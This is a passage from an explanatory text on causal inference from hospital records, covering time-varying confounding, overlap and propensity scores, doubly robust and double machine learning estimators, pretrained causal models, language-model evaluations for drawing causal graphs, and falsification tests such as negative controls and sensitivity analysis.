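A proxy works much better if the doctors relied on it. If they judged the patient's kidneys only by a blood test, kidney disease influenced treatment only through the test result. Adjusting for the result then closes that path completely, however poorly the test measures the disease. This is another reason to ask doctors what they looked at. Machine learning can help because, as Tjandra and colleagues point out, it can adjust for images and clinical notes that older methods handle badly. A nurse's note that a patient needs help to stand may indicate frailty,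 provided the nurse wrote it before the treatment decision.

Proximal causal learning, a newer approach, uses two different kinds of proxies to correct for an unmeasured confounder. It needs its own assumptions about how the proxies relate to treatment and outcome. Gutman and colleagues say that these relationships are commonly unknown, and that few methods are available when they are.

### Confounders that earlier treatment affects

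So far each patient has faced one treatment decision. Suppose now that the hospital can give severely ill patients a second dose a day after the first, and that doctors consider the patient's temperature when deciding whether to give it. Next-day fever is then a mediator for the first dose and a confounder for the second. An analyst who wants the effect of both doses together seems to need to adjust for fever because of the second dose and to leave it out because of the first.

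As before, 50% of patients who had the first dose still have a fever, compared with 75% of those who didn't. For patients with a fever, the second dose lowers the risk of death from 60% to 50%. For patients without a fever, the risk is 20% with or without the second dose. Doctors give the second dose to 80% of patients with a fever and 20% of those without.

| Method | Deaths with both doses | Deaths with neither | Estimated effect |
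|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore fever | 44% | 37% | +7 points |
| Adjust for fever in the usual way | 36.5% | 42% | −5.5 points |
| Adjust in sequence | 35% | 50% | −15 points |

Only the last row is right. Ignoring fever makes the drug look harmful because the second dose went mostly to patients who were doing badly. The usual adjustment applies the same overall fever rate, 55%, to both strategies and so gives the first dose no credit for reducing fever. The correct calculation is a version of the g-formula for treatment over time. For first dose t₁, second dose t₂ and fever L, it is

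E[Y(t₁, t₂)] = Σₗ E[Y | T₁ = t₁, L = l, T₂ = t₂] P(L = l | T₁ = t₁).

The last factor is the fever rate under the chosen first dose. With both doses, the risk is 0.50 × 50% + 0.50 × 20% = 35%. With neither, it is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. The method assumes ignorability at each decision, given everything recorded up to then.

Evidence for Action's *Methods Notes* (2021) uses the effect of housing subsidies on children's cognition to illustrate a further problem. A subsidy can change a family's later income, and an unmeasured factor can affect both that income and the child's cognition. Later income is then a collider, and adjusting for it links the subsidy to the unmeasured factor. Ordinary regression, stratification and matching are biased in such cases.

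### Asking a language model

Drawing a graph takes experts a long time, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. In an early test, *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (Huntington-Klein and Murray, 2024) asked models about confounders in the Coronary Drug Project, a heart disease trial for which experts had published lists of confounders. The models were only slightly more likely to call a variable a confounder if it was on the experts' lists, even though their training data included text about the right answers. Changing the order of multiple-choice options could also change a model's answer.

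Other early results looked much better, partly because models had memorized the test. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave a model the name and variables of well-known benchmark graphs but none of the arrows. The model reproduced every arrow in three small graphs. The researchers then collected four graphs that experts had drawn more recently. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of correct arrows that were proposed, and a perfect score is 1.

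| Expert graph | Variables | Best language model method | Best method using only data | Better of two combined methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory | 11 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

On Asia, an old benchmark graph, the same language model method scored 0.93. Experts also disagree about the newer graphs. The Alzheimer's graph includes any arrow that at least two of five experts drew, so a low score may partly reflect real uncertainty.

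In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, for every ordered pair in six published causal graphs. The models identified far too many direct causes. They called 40% of indirect effects direct, and accepted 36% of reversed arrows, compared with 28% of other false arrows. In over 80% of the indirect and reversed cases, the model's stated confidence was at least 80%.

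Extra arrows often lead an analyst to adjust for more than necessary. Reversed arrows are worse because they can make a mediator look like a confounder, as happens when a model draws an arrow from fever to treatment instead of from treatment to fever.

Stronger models do better at choosing covariates. *SurroPilot* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 found 88% of the covariates experts had chosen for an HIV dataset and always identified the mediator, a count of immune cells at 20 weeks. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset about a heavily studied disease.

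*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 causal questions from political science papers and textbooks. Given the question, the data and a description of the variables, the model included all the necessary covariates in 76% of cases and avoided harmful ones in 94%, but did both in only 71%. Its full specification was correct for 30% of the 40 questions that relied on ignorability. That figure is hard to generalize from, because 24 of the 28 failures came from one group of questions about home visits to children, where the model mistook an observational study for a randomized trial.

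Combining language models with data or human checks seems more promising. *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) found that graphs written by language models contained more true links than graphs learned from data alone, but also more false ones. Repeatedly testing a language model's suggestions against data gave the best results. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) notes that the single-prompt approach has worked only for graphs of up to five variables in well-understood settings. Its own method splits the task into five steps and displays the graph and the model's reasoning beside the patient's record for checking.

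Newer models will probably score higher on all these tests, and models can already suggest variables to adjust for that an analyst might forget. But even complete medical knowledge would not include what this hospital's doctors looked at before prescribing, so someone would have to give the model that information.

### When ignorability is implausible

If doctors acted on something nobody recorded, an analyst can calculate how strong that hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, or use a design that replaces ignorability with a different assumption. Sawarni and colleagues describe the three most common designs of this kind.

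An instrumental variable design uses the instrument instead of adjusting for it. The doctor on duty must affect treatment, affect death only through treatment, and be unrelated to the patients' potential outcomes. The method usually also assumes that nobody would get the drug from the reluctant doctor but not from the eager one. The estimate is the difference in death rates between the two doctors' patients, divided by the difference in their treatment rates. In the frailty example, 25% of each doctor's patients die, so the estimate is zero, which is correct even though nobody recorded frailty. In general, the estimate applies only to patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see.

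A regression discontinuity design is possible if, say, the hospital gives the drug to everyone with a risk score above 70. It compares patients just above the cutoff with patients just below it and assumes their outcomes would have been nearly the same without the drug. The assumption fails if doctors raise the scores of patients they want to treat. The estimated effect applies to patients near the cutoff and may not hold for anyone else.

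A difference-in-differences design compares changes over time. If the death rate falls from 26% to 19% in a hospital that adopts the drug and from 24% to 22% in one that doesn't, the drug's estimated effect in the hospital that adopted it is −5 percentage points. The two hospitals can start at different rates, but the design assumes that without the drug both rates would have changed by the same amount. If the first hospital also hired more nurses that year, the estimate includes the effect of the extra nurses.

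Language models also often fail with these designs. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose a design for each of 23 research settings before seeing any data, then carry it out on simulated data with a reference answer. The models got both the estimate and its standard error right 15% of the time with their own designs, and 51.5% of the time when the researchers supplied the reference design and the technical details for carrying it out.

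## Checking overlap and estimating the effect with machine learning

An analyst can partly check overlap, but not ignorability, by counting patients. If all ten patients of some kind got the drug, the doctors may always give it to such patients. Or they may withhold it one time in five, in which case there is still an 11% chance that all ten would get it.

### Inspecting the propensity scores

Analysts can check overlap on a single yes-or-no covariate by counting the treated and untreated patients in each group. When there are hundreds of covariates, hardly any two patients are alike, so analysts fit a model that predicts the probability of treatment from the covariates they have decided to adjust for. This probability is the patient's estimated propensity score. They then plot the scores of treated and untreated patients as two histograms on the same axis. The scores should come from a model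 that was not trained on the patients being scored, because memorizing who got the drug makes overlap look worse than it is.

In the hospital example, each histogram has only two bars. The mild patients are at 0.2, with 120 treated and 480 untreated, and the severe patients are at 0.8, with 320 treated and 80 untreated. In real data, overlap is usually poorest near 0 and 1, where one group may have many patients and the other few or none. The analyst should find out who these patients are and ask the doctors about them. Tjandra and colleagues note that such conversations can identify settings where overlap is impossible, as it would be for patients allergic to the drug.

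*Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026), a simulation study, shows how little evidence there can be when almost everyone in a group is unexposed. It groups simulated patients who have the same values for eight characteristics. One group has 57 unexposed patients, 44% of whom had the outcome, and one exposed patient, who did not. The estimated effect for that group is −44 percentage points. Another group has 16 unexposed patients and one exposed patient, and an estimated effect of +56 points. In both groups, the estimate would have changed by 100 points if the exposed patient had had the opposite outcome.

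A very accurate propensity model is a bad sign, because it means that the covariates nearly determine who gets treated, which leaves few comparable patients. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show that if every patient's propensity score lies between η and 1 − η, no model can predict treatment correctly more than 1 − η of the time. In the hospital, η is 0.2, so the limit is 80%. Predicting that severe patients got the drug and mild ones didn't reaches this limit exactly, since it is right for 320 + 480 = 800 of the 1,000 patients. If a model were right 99% of the time, some patients would have had at most a 1% chance of one of the two options.

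Poor accuracy proves much less, because the model may be a bad one. Suppose doctors treat everyone aged 50 to 70 and nobody else, and patients' ages are spread symmetrically around 60. Logistic regression on age would find no upward or downward trend and give every patient the same score. The histograms would match perfectly, although no two patients of the same age received different treatment. Testing several kinds of model on held-back records helps avoid this mistake.

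### How much information the untreated patients carry

To estimate the death rate if the hospital had treated no one, an analyst can weight each untreated patient by one over that patient's chance of going untreated. Severe patients had a 20% chance, so each of the 80 untreated ones gets a weight of 5, and together they represent all 400 severe patients. The 480 untreated mild patients each get a weight of 1.25 and represent all 600 mild ones.

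Unequal weights waste information, because the result depends heavily on a few people. The effective sample size measures this. It is the number of equally weighted patients who would give about the same precision, assuming outcomes vary equally in both groups:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (80 × 5² + 480 × 1.25²) = 1,000,000 / 2,750 ≈ 364.

The 560 untreated patients therefore carry the information of about 364.

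If doctors had treated 99% of severe patients, only 4 would have gone untreated, each with a weight of 100. The calculation becomes

1,000² / (4 × 100² + 480 × 1.25²) = 1,000,000 / 40,750 ≈ 25.

There are still 484 untreated patients, but they provide only about as much information as 25 would. If one more of those four severe patients had died, the estimated death rate without treatment would rise by 10 points, which is more than the drug's effect. The standard error of that death rate is also about 10 points, compared with 2.4 at the original treatment rates.

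If doctors had treated every severe patient, weighting could not make up for the lack of untreated severe patients. The records would still give the death rate with everyone treated, 19% as before. The death rate with no one treated would be 0.40 × q + 0.60 × 0.10, where q is the unknown share of severe patients who would die without the drug.

| Severe patients who would die untreated (q) | Deaths if no one is treated | Effect of treating everyone |
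|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 19 − 6 = 13 points of harm |
| 100% | 46% | 19 − 46 = 27 points of benefit |

The data alone show only that the effect lies between these two values. The range is 40 points wide because 40% of patients have no untreated counterparts, and more records from the same hospital would not narrow it. Narrowing it requires an extra assumption. If doctors are sure that the drug never raises a severe patient's risk of death, q is at least 40%, and the benefit is between 3 and 27 points.

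Software can hide this problem by extrapolating. A regression that assumes the drug has the same effect on everyone would estimate a 5-point benefit from the mild patients and apply it to the severe ones. The result would be an estimate of 5 points with a narrow confidence interval, even though the true effect in the example is 7.

### Why more covariates make overlap harder

Analysts often add covariates to make ignorability more plausible. D'Amour and colleagues point out that this also makes treatment easier to predict, which weakens overlap. Suppose half of all patients get a drug, and each of many unrelated characteristics is present in 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones. These characteristics predict treatment weakly one at a time but strongly when combined.

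| Number of characteristics | Accuracy of the best propensity model | Patients with a score between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | 73% | 82% |
| 100 | 98% | 6% |

Propensity scores can stay away from 0 and 1 as the number of covariates grows only if treated and untreated patients become more and more alike on the average covariate. D'Amour and colleagues prove this for covariates that are not too strongly correlated. Analysts who assume overlap with hundreds of covariates may not realize that they are also making this demanding assumption.

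Extra covariates don't reduce overlap if they don't affect treatment. If the hospital's doctors consider only severity, the true propensity scores remain 20% and 80% however many columns the dataset has. But ignorability then has to hold given severity alone. Leaving out instruments, such as the doctor on duty, also improves overlap without weakening ignorability.

### Trimming and reweighting

Analysts often respond to poor overlap by trimming, which means dropping patients whose scores are too close to 0 or 1. This makes the estimate more stable but changes which patients it applies to. If doctors treat 99% of severe patients and the analyst drops everyone with a score above 90%, only mild patients remain. The estimated benefit is then 5 points instead of 7, and it applies only to mild patients.

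Trimming can also remove most of the data. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of patients who remain can't exceed the best propensity model's error rate divided by the cut-off. In the table above, the error rate with 100 characteristics is 2.2%, so a 10% cut-off can keep at most 22% of patients, and it actually keeps 6%.

Analysts can instead give less weight to patients with extreme scores. One method, overlap weighting, weights each patient by the probability of receiving the treatment they did not receive. When 99% of severe patients are treated, overlap weighting estimates a benefit of 5.2 points, because severe patients make up only 4% of the weighted population. The method drops no patients, but its estimate still mostly describes mild patients.

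It sometimes helps to ask about a different population from the start. Estimating the effect on untreated patients requires treated patients who resemble them, but it doesn't require every treated patient to have an untreated counterpart. If every severe patient got the drug, all the untreated patients are mild, and an analyst can use the records to estimate that the drug would have lowered their death rate by 5 points. That may be what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to extend the drug to them. The report should describe the chosen population in terms a doctor can recognize, such as "mild cases", and not only as a range of propensity scores.

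### Separate models for each outcome

The adjustment formula needs only four death rates when there is one covariate, but with many covariates, a model has to estimate the risk of death for each kind of patient, with and without treatment. The simplest approach, called a T-learner, fits one model to treated patients and another to untreated patients, uses both to predict every patient's risk, and averages the difference. An S-learner fits a single model with treatment as one of its inputs.

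Tjandra and colleagues warn that S-learners and T-learners are both fragile. Machine learning methods usually use regularization, which favours simpler models to improve prediction. An S-learner may therefore shrink the influence of treatment towards zero, especially when other inputs predict death much better. A T-learner subtracts one model's prediction from another's, and the errors from the two models can be large relative to the effect. An error of 2 percentage points is small for a predicted risk of 40% but large for an estimated difference of 5 points.

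### The doubly robust score

A better approach combines the outcome models with the propensity model. Write m₁(X) and m₀(X) for a patient's predicted risk with and without treatment, and e(X) for the estimated propensity score. The doubly robust score for each patient is

m₁(X) − m₀(X) + T·(Y − m₁(X)) / e(X) − (1 − T)·(Y − m₀(X)) / (1 − e(X)),

and the estimated effect is its average over all patients. The first two terms are the outcome models' answer. The other two correct it with the models' errors on patients whose outcomes are known, weighted so that those patients represent everybody.

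If the outcome models ignore severity, they predict a 30.5% risk of death for every patient with treatment and 15.7% without, so used alone they imply that the drug raises the death rate by 14.7 percentage points. Among treated patients, they predict 97.5 deaths in severe cases, where 128 occurred, and 36.5 in mild cases, where 6 occurred. Weighting these errors by 1.25 for severe patients and 5 for mild patients lowers the estimated death rate under treatment by 11.5 points, to 19%. The same correction for untreated patients raises their estimate from 15.7% to 26%. The corrected estimate is that the drug lowers the death rate by 7 points, even though the outcome models were badly wrong.

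| Outcome models | Propensity model | Estimated effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Use severity | Uses severity | −7 points |
| Ignore severity | Uses severity | −7 points |
| Use severity | Ignores severity | −7 points |
| Ignore severity | Ignores severity | +14.7 points |

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right. In practice both are usually slightly wrong, and the error in the estimate is roughly the product of their errors. If the predicted risks under treatment are 5 points too high and the propensity scores are 10% too high, the estimated death rate under treatment is off by about half a point. The outcome model alone would be off by 5 points.

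### Double machine learning

Flexible models cause a further problem when they learn from the same patients whose outcomes they then correct. A model that has memorized who died makes no errors on those patients, so the correction disappears. Cross-fitting prevents this:

1. Split the patients at random into, say, five groups.
2. Fit the outcome and propensity models on four of the groups.
3. Use these models to calculate the scores of patients in the fifth group.
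4. Repeat until every patient has a score, then average the scores.

The spread of the scores also gives a standard error. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) combined cross-fitting with scores that small errors in the fitted models barely affect, a property called Neyman orthogonality. The doubly robust score has this property. The combination, called double machine learning, lets analysts use almost any prediction method and still get a valid confidence interval, as long as the models improve fast enough with more data. Roughly, when the number of patients grows sixteenfold, each model's error has to fall by more than half. The product of the two errors then falls more than fourfold, while the chance error in the estimate falls fourfold.

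Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, tested each component of the method in simulations based on 9,915 American households. The treatment was eligibility for a 401(k) pension plan, and the outcome was net financial assets. The true average effect in the simulations was about $6,889. All the methods used random forests with the same settings.

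| Method | Cross-fitting | Bias | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome models only | Yes | $595 | 83% |
| Propensity weighting only | Yes | $756 | 85% |
| Doubly robust score | No | $142 | 91% |
| Doubly robust score | Yes | $47 | 94.5% |

The intervals in the first two rows even used the true spread of the estimates, which a real analyst would not know. Cross-fitting mattered more in another of their simulations, where only six of 200 instruments were useful. Boosted trees without cross-fitting produced intervals that missed the true value in all 1,000 runs, while 96% of the intervals with cross-fitting contained it.

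The requirement that the models improve fast enough is hard to check. Ahrens and colleagues note that no known method meets it for arbitrary relationships among many covariates, and that standard software settings may not meet it even in easier cases. Analysts should therefore try several kinds of model. The textbook chapter *Machine Learning for Causal Inference* used three very different methods to estimate the average effect of eligibility in the real 401(k) data and got similar results, between $8,053 and $8,729. But in a study of pay on an online job platform, where the covariates included text, Ahrens and colleagues found that reasonable methods gave substantially different answers.

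The random split also affects the estimate. In a study of hospital admission and medical spending, five splits of the same data gave estimates from $3,204 to $3,486 for one group of 404 people. Ahrens and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with different splits and reporting the median, with a standard error that accounts for the variation between splits.

None of this protects against failed identification. In the earlier example with unrecorded kidney failure, the true benefit is 5.4 points, but double machine learning would still give 7. "Doubly robust" refers to errors in two fitted models, and a missing confounder makes both of them wrong. Poor overlap is also a problem. The score divides by the propensity, so one surprising death in a patient with a propensity of 1% can change the whole estimate.

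### Pretrained causal models

Since 2025, researchers have built neural networks that estimate effects in a new dataset without further training. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes how they work. The developers write a program that randomly generates sets of equations for covariates, treatment and outcome. Each set produces a dataset like a hospital's, with one outcome per patient. Because the developers know the equations, they can also calculate the true effect. They train the network on a huge number of these datasets, adjusting its weights to reduce the error in its predicted effects. An analyst can then give it real records and get an estimate in seconds.

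The causal assumptions of these models come from the worlds used to train them. CausalPFN, one of the first, was trained only on worlds where ignorability, overlap and SUTVA hold. Its estimate from the hospital's records therefore can't account for the possibility that doctors might have acted on unrecorded kidney failure. Do-PFN, another early model, was trained on worlds with hidden confounders as well, so that its estimates could be more uncertain when several effects fit the same data. CausalFM has separate versions for different identification strategies, including instrumental variables, and the analyst has to choose the right one. Some newer models return a range of effects when hidden confounding is possible.

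Stith and colleagues compared these three models with conventional methods on simulated data based on a well-known study of job training. They allowed up to 15 minutes to tune each component model of the conventional methods. The errors below are percentages of the true average effect, for two versions of the data.

| Method | Error, first version | Error, second version | Typical running time |
|---|---|---|---|
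| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 2 minutes |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| T-learner | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Double machine learning | 34% | 29% | 30 minutes |
| Propensity weighting | 15% | 8% | Not reported |

CausalPFN was competitive and far faster, while the other two pretrained models estimated effects close to zero. The simplest conventional methods did better here than double machine learning, so the theoretical advantages of double machine learning don't guarantee the smallest error in a given dataset.

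CausalPFN's uncertainty intervals are less reliable than its estimates. Schulman, Bynum and Wald (2026), in *Unit-Level Aggregation Breaks Coverage in Causal Foundation Models*, checked its 95% intervals for the average effect on 40 datasets from a standard benchmark. After the model's own calibration step, only 8 of the 40 intervals contained the true value. CausalPFN predicts each patient's effect separately and then averages the predictions as if their errors were independent. But if the model is wrong about how the drug works, its errors will tend to go in the same direction for every patient, and averaging doesn't remove a shared error. The correlation between two patients' errors on this benchmark was only 0.02, but with 4,802 patients that makes the variance of the average 1 + 4,801 × 0.02 ≈ 97 times what it would be if the errors were independent. Schulman and colleagues added components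 that predict the average for a whole group jointly, and the intervals then contained the true value in about 90% of 240 datasets, compared with 53% for the original model.

More data doesn't always correct the estimates either. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can give a network a strong prior that confounding is weak, and that the resulting bias can remain however many patients the dataset contains. The paper's remedy is to correct the network's output with the doubly robust score.

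### The dispute over synthetic benchmarks

All these accuracy figures come from data that are at least partly artificial, because real records never contain both potential outcomes. Comparisons with randomized trials, covered later, are rarer. Critics object that artificial data are too simple and that researchers tend to design them in ways that suit their own methods. When Curth and others changed only the outcome equations of a popular benchmark, so that the treatment effect became linear, the methods that ranked best changed substantially.

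Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept much of this criticism but defend synthetic experiments, because researchers can know the true effect and break one assumption at a time to see what happens only in artificial data. They argue that the problem is how researchers use such data, since researchers usually test a method only where all its assumptions hold, and they vary too little between runs.

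One of their examples is RealCause, the software that generated the job-training data in the comparison above. It imitates a real dataset to produce new ones with known effects. On a different dataset, where the true average effect was 4.02, Poinsot and colleagues reproduced the published error of 0.17. Changing only the random seed raised the average error to 0.38, with a maximum of 1.77, and the error reached 9.45 with other versions of the dataset. The rankings also changed between runs, so that the best method in one run could be among the worst in another.

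Stith and colleagues averaged over ten simulated datasets for each version of the job-training data, which reduces this problem, and the gap between CausalPFN and the two weakest pretrained models is too large to dismiss. The smaller gaps between CausalPFN and the best conventional methods are less trustworthy, since the ranking of these methods changes from one version to the other. RealCause also generates outcomes from the recorded covariates alone, so ignorability holds. Researchers would also have to leave a confounder out of the data to learn how these methods would perform at the hospital, where nobody knows whether the doctors took frailty into account.

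## Testing the assumptions and measuring how far they can fail

No analysis of the hospital's records can settle whether the doctors took frailty into account. For severe patients, ignorability implies that

P(Y(1) = 1 | T = 1, severe) = P(Y(1) = 1 | T = 0, severe).

The records show that the left-hand side is 40%. The right-hand side is the share of untreated severe patients who would have died on the drug, and the records are consistent with any value of it, as in the earlier example of unrecorded kidney failure. Gutman and colleagues therefore describe ignorability as provably untestable from data.

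A test of ignorability requires another assumption from outside the data. If the test fails, at least one of the two assumptions is false. If it passes, ignorability may still be false, because the test can miss weak confounding and can't detect some kinds at all. *Safer causal inference*, a doctoral thesis (Karlsson, 2026), calls such tests falsification methods because they can refute ignorability but can't confirm it.

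One easy test is to compare estimates that adjust for different sets of covariates. According to the causal graph drawn earlier, adjusting for severity alone is sufficient, and so is adjusting for both severity and age, so the two estimates should differ only by chance. If they differ by more than that, the graph is probably wrong. Even if they agree, frailty may still be biasing both equally.

### Outcomes and treatments with no effect

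A negative control is an outcome that the treatment can't affect, or a treatment that can't affect the outcome. The analyst repeats the main analysis with the control in place of the real outcome or treatment. Any association that remains after adjustment must come from bias or chance. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) credits Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen with popularizing the term among epidemiologists in 2010.

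Suppose the hospital's charts record whether each patient had a serious fall in the year before admission. A drug given at admission can't prevent earlier falls. If 10% of treated severe patients and 20% of untreated ones had fallen, the two groups already differed in some way that severity doesn't capture. The analyst could also keep death as the outcome and replace the drug with something that shouldn't affect survival, such as a hearing test. If patients who had a hearing test survive more often, doctors probably order the test for the fitter ones.

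A negative control test also assumes that the control shares the hidden confounders of the real comparison. If doctors withheld the drug because of kidney disease, and kidney disease doesn't cause falls, a test that uses falls as the control will miss that confounding. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% gave a reason to expect the bias to be shared.

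A small sample can also hide a problem. If 10% of severe patients in both groups had fallen, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still extend about 7 percentage points either way. Bots and colleagues advise deciding in advance what will count as a null result. Two opposing biases can also cancel out. *Negative controls*, a paper about the method's caveats, gives measurement error as one cause of false alarms. For example, the treated patients' charts might be less complete.

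Some researchers use dozens of negative controls at once. Schuemie and others estimated the effects of drugs that should not affect the outcome, 37 in one application and 67 in another, and used the spread of the estimates to recalibrate p-values. This works only if the controls have the same mix of biases as the real comparison, and it makes real effects easier to miss.

### Vaccines that seemed to work before the flu arrived

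Observational studies had long found that older people who get a flu shot die much less often during the flu season. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) tested this finding in 72,527 people aged 65 and over, followed for eight years. A flu vaccine should do little when there is hardly any flu, so the study used the periods outside the season as a control.

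| Period | Risk of death, vaccinated relative to unvaccinated | Risk of hospitalization for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before flu season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During flu season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After flu season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

People vaccinated against influenza were 61% less likely than unvaccinated people to die before the flu season started, when the vaccine could not yet have had a benefit. This bias was large enough to account for the whole apparent benefit during the season. Adjusting for diagnoses in medical records, the usual remedy, made the bias worse by moving the estimates further from 1. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* found the same two patterns among about 140,000 older people in Manitoba.

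The systematic review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* reports an objection to this reading from Hak and others, who suggested that some flu circulates in the months around the season. But that can't easily explain why the vaccine looked better before the season than during it. The review also reports that when Wong and others reanalysed a database from an earlier cohort study using an instrumental variable, the off-season effect disappeared. This supports the view that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

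Studies of COVID-19 vaccines have the same problem. *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines* (Lyth, Spreco and colleagues, 2026) studied 245,696 Swedes aged 65 and over. After adjustment, the all-cause death rate among the vaccinated was 0.43 times the rate among the unvaccinated. Of the unvaccinated, 2,215 died but only 295 were hospitalized with COVID-19, so even a perfect vaccine could hardly have halved deaths. The estimated effectiveness against hospitalization fell only from 75% to 69% when the researchers simulated a population with less of this bias. The simulation is a rough guide, though, because it removed everyone who had died during the study.

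*Assessing healthy vaccinee effect in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies* (Chemaitelly, Ayoub and colleagues, 2025) matched vaccinated and unvaccinated people in Qatar exactly on sex, age group, nationality, existing illnesses and previous infection. In the first six months, the death rate from causes other than COVID-19 was still 0.35 times as high among the vaccinated as among the unvaccinated. Later the ratio was 1.52, perhaps because many of the sickest unvaccinated people had already died. Over the whole study it was 0.76, so the overall figure understates the early bias.

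A treatment may still work even if a study fails the test. In the same study, two doses of the vaccine appeared 95.9% effective against severe, critical or fatal COVID-19. If confounding had multiplied the rate of such cases by 0.35, as it apparently did for other deaths early on, the vaccine would still have been about 88% effective.

### Made-up treatments

Tjandra and colleagues also recommend a global null analysis, which tests the method on an invented treatment that has no effect. For the hospital, a computer could randomly label 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones as "treated", whatever treatment they received, and leave all recorded deaths unchanged. On average, the death rate would be 33% with the invented treatment and 13.7% without it, because severe patients die more often. An analysis that adjusts properly for severity should estimate an effect near zero. Over many repetitions,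 about 95% of its 95% intervals should contain zero.

This test catches programming errors, poorly fitted models and intervals that are too narrow. It can't detect a hidden confounder, because the computer assigned the invented treatment using severity alone, so ignorability holds by construction. Gutman and colleagues suggest a companion test that keeps the real covariates and treatments but simulates the outcomes with a known effect. This shows whether there are enough records to detect an effect if there is one.

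### Comparing several hospitals

Records from many hospitals allow a test of ignorability that needs no randomized data. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022), by Karlsson and Krijthe, assumes independent causal mechanisms, which here means that how a hospital's doctors choose whom to treat doesn't help predict how well its patients would do with or without the drug. If ignorability also holds, hospitals' treatment rates should be unrelated to their death rates among patients with the same treatment and covariates.

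Suppose the drug does nothing and every patient's illness is equally severe. In every hospital, doctors give the drug to 75% of frail patients and 25% of others. Death rates are also the same in every hospital, at 40% for frail patients and 10% for others. Only the share of frail patients varies between hospitals, and nobody records it.

| Frail patients (unrecorded) | Patients treated | Deaths among untreated | Deaths among treated |
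|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 12% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| 80% | 65% | 27% | 38% |

The hospitals that treat more patients have higher death rates in both groups, which reveals the confounder. In simulations and in tests with partly real data about twins, the method detected confounding in most cases, especially when the bias was large. A later version, *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025), fits a treatment model and an outcome model at each site, then tests whether their coefficients are related across sites. Karlsson reports that this version makes better use of limited data.

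If every hospital had the same share of frail patients, treatment and death rates would not be related across hospitals, and the test would miss the confounding. It would also have little power with only five or six hospitals, however many patients each one had. The test can also raise a false alarm if richer hospitals both prescribe more of the drug and have better nurses, because treatment and death rates will then be related even without confounding within a hospital. Karlsson warns against accepting the independence assumption at face value, because it can't be tested directly either.

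### Comparing with a small trial

If a randomized trial of the same drug exists, the analyst can compare its results with the records for each kind of patient. For every x, the difference

E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]

should be the same in both, apart from chance. This test assumes transportability, meaning that the drug has the same effect on patients with the same covariates in the trial as in the hospital. As Karlsson notes, the test therefore looks for one kind of hidden variable, confounders, while assuming that another kind is absent, namely hidden factors that change the drug's effect and are more common in one population. The same variable can be both.

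The earlier example of patients with failing kidneys is a case of this. Suppose the trial excluded the severe patients from whom doctors had withheld the drug because their kidneys were failing. The death rates in the trial would be 40% with the drug and 50% without it, as in the records, and the test would pass. Yet across all severe patients, the drug lowers the death rate by 6 percentage points, not the 10 found in both the trial and the records.

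A small trial can also miss large errors. With 100 severe patients in each arm, its estimate would be uncertain by about 14 points either way, so it could hardly distinguish a 10-point benefit from no benefit at all. (Large-scale comparisons between trials and observational studies are a separate subject.)

### How much confounding would it take?

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden confounder, if one exists, would have to be to change the conclusion. Karlsson traces the method to the 1950s dispute over smoking. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Cornfield and others replied in 1959 that such a factor would need roughly a tenfold association to explain the data, which most experts found implausible.

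The simplest version is a product. Suppose frailty raises the risk of death by δ, with or without the drug, and the share of frail patients is higher by γ among untreated patients than among treated ones of the same severity. Then

estimated effect = true effect − δ × γ.

If frailty raises the risk of death by 20 percentage points and is 35 points more common among the untreated, the bias is 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07, enough to explain the hospital's entire 7-point benefit. The drug would then prevent 3 deaths per 100 severe patients and cause 2 per 100 mild ones, and its average effect across all patients would be zero.

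| Increase in risk of death from the hidden factor | Gap between the arms that erases the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 points |
| 20 points | 35 points |
| 30 points | 23 points |
| 50 points | 14 points |

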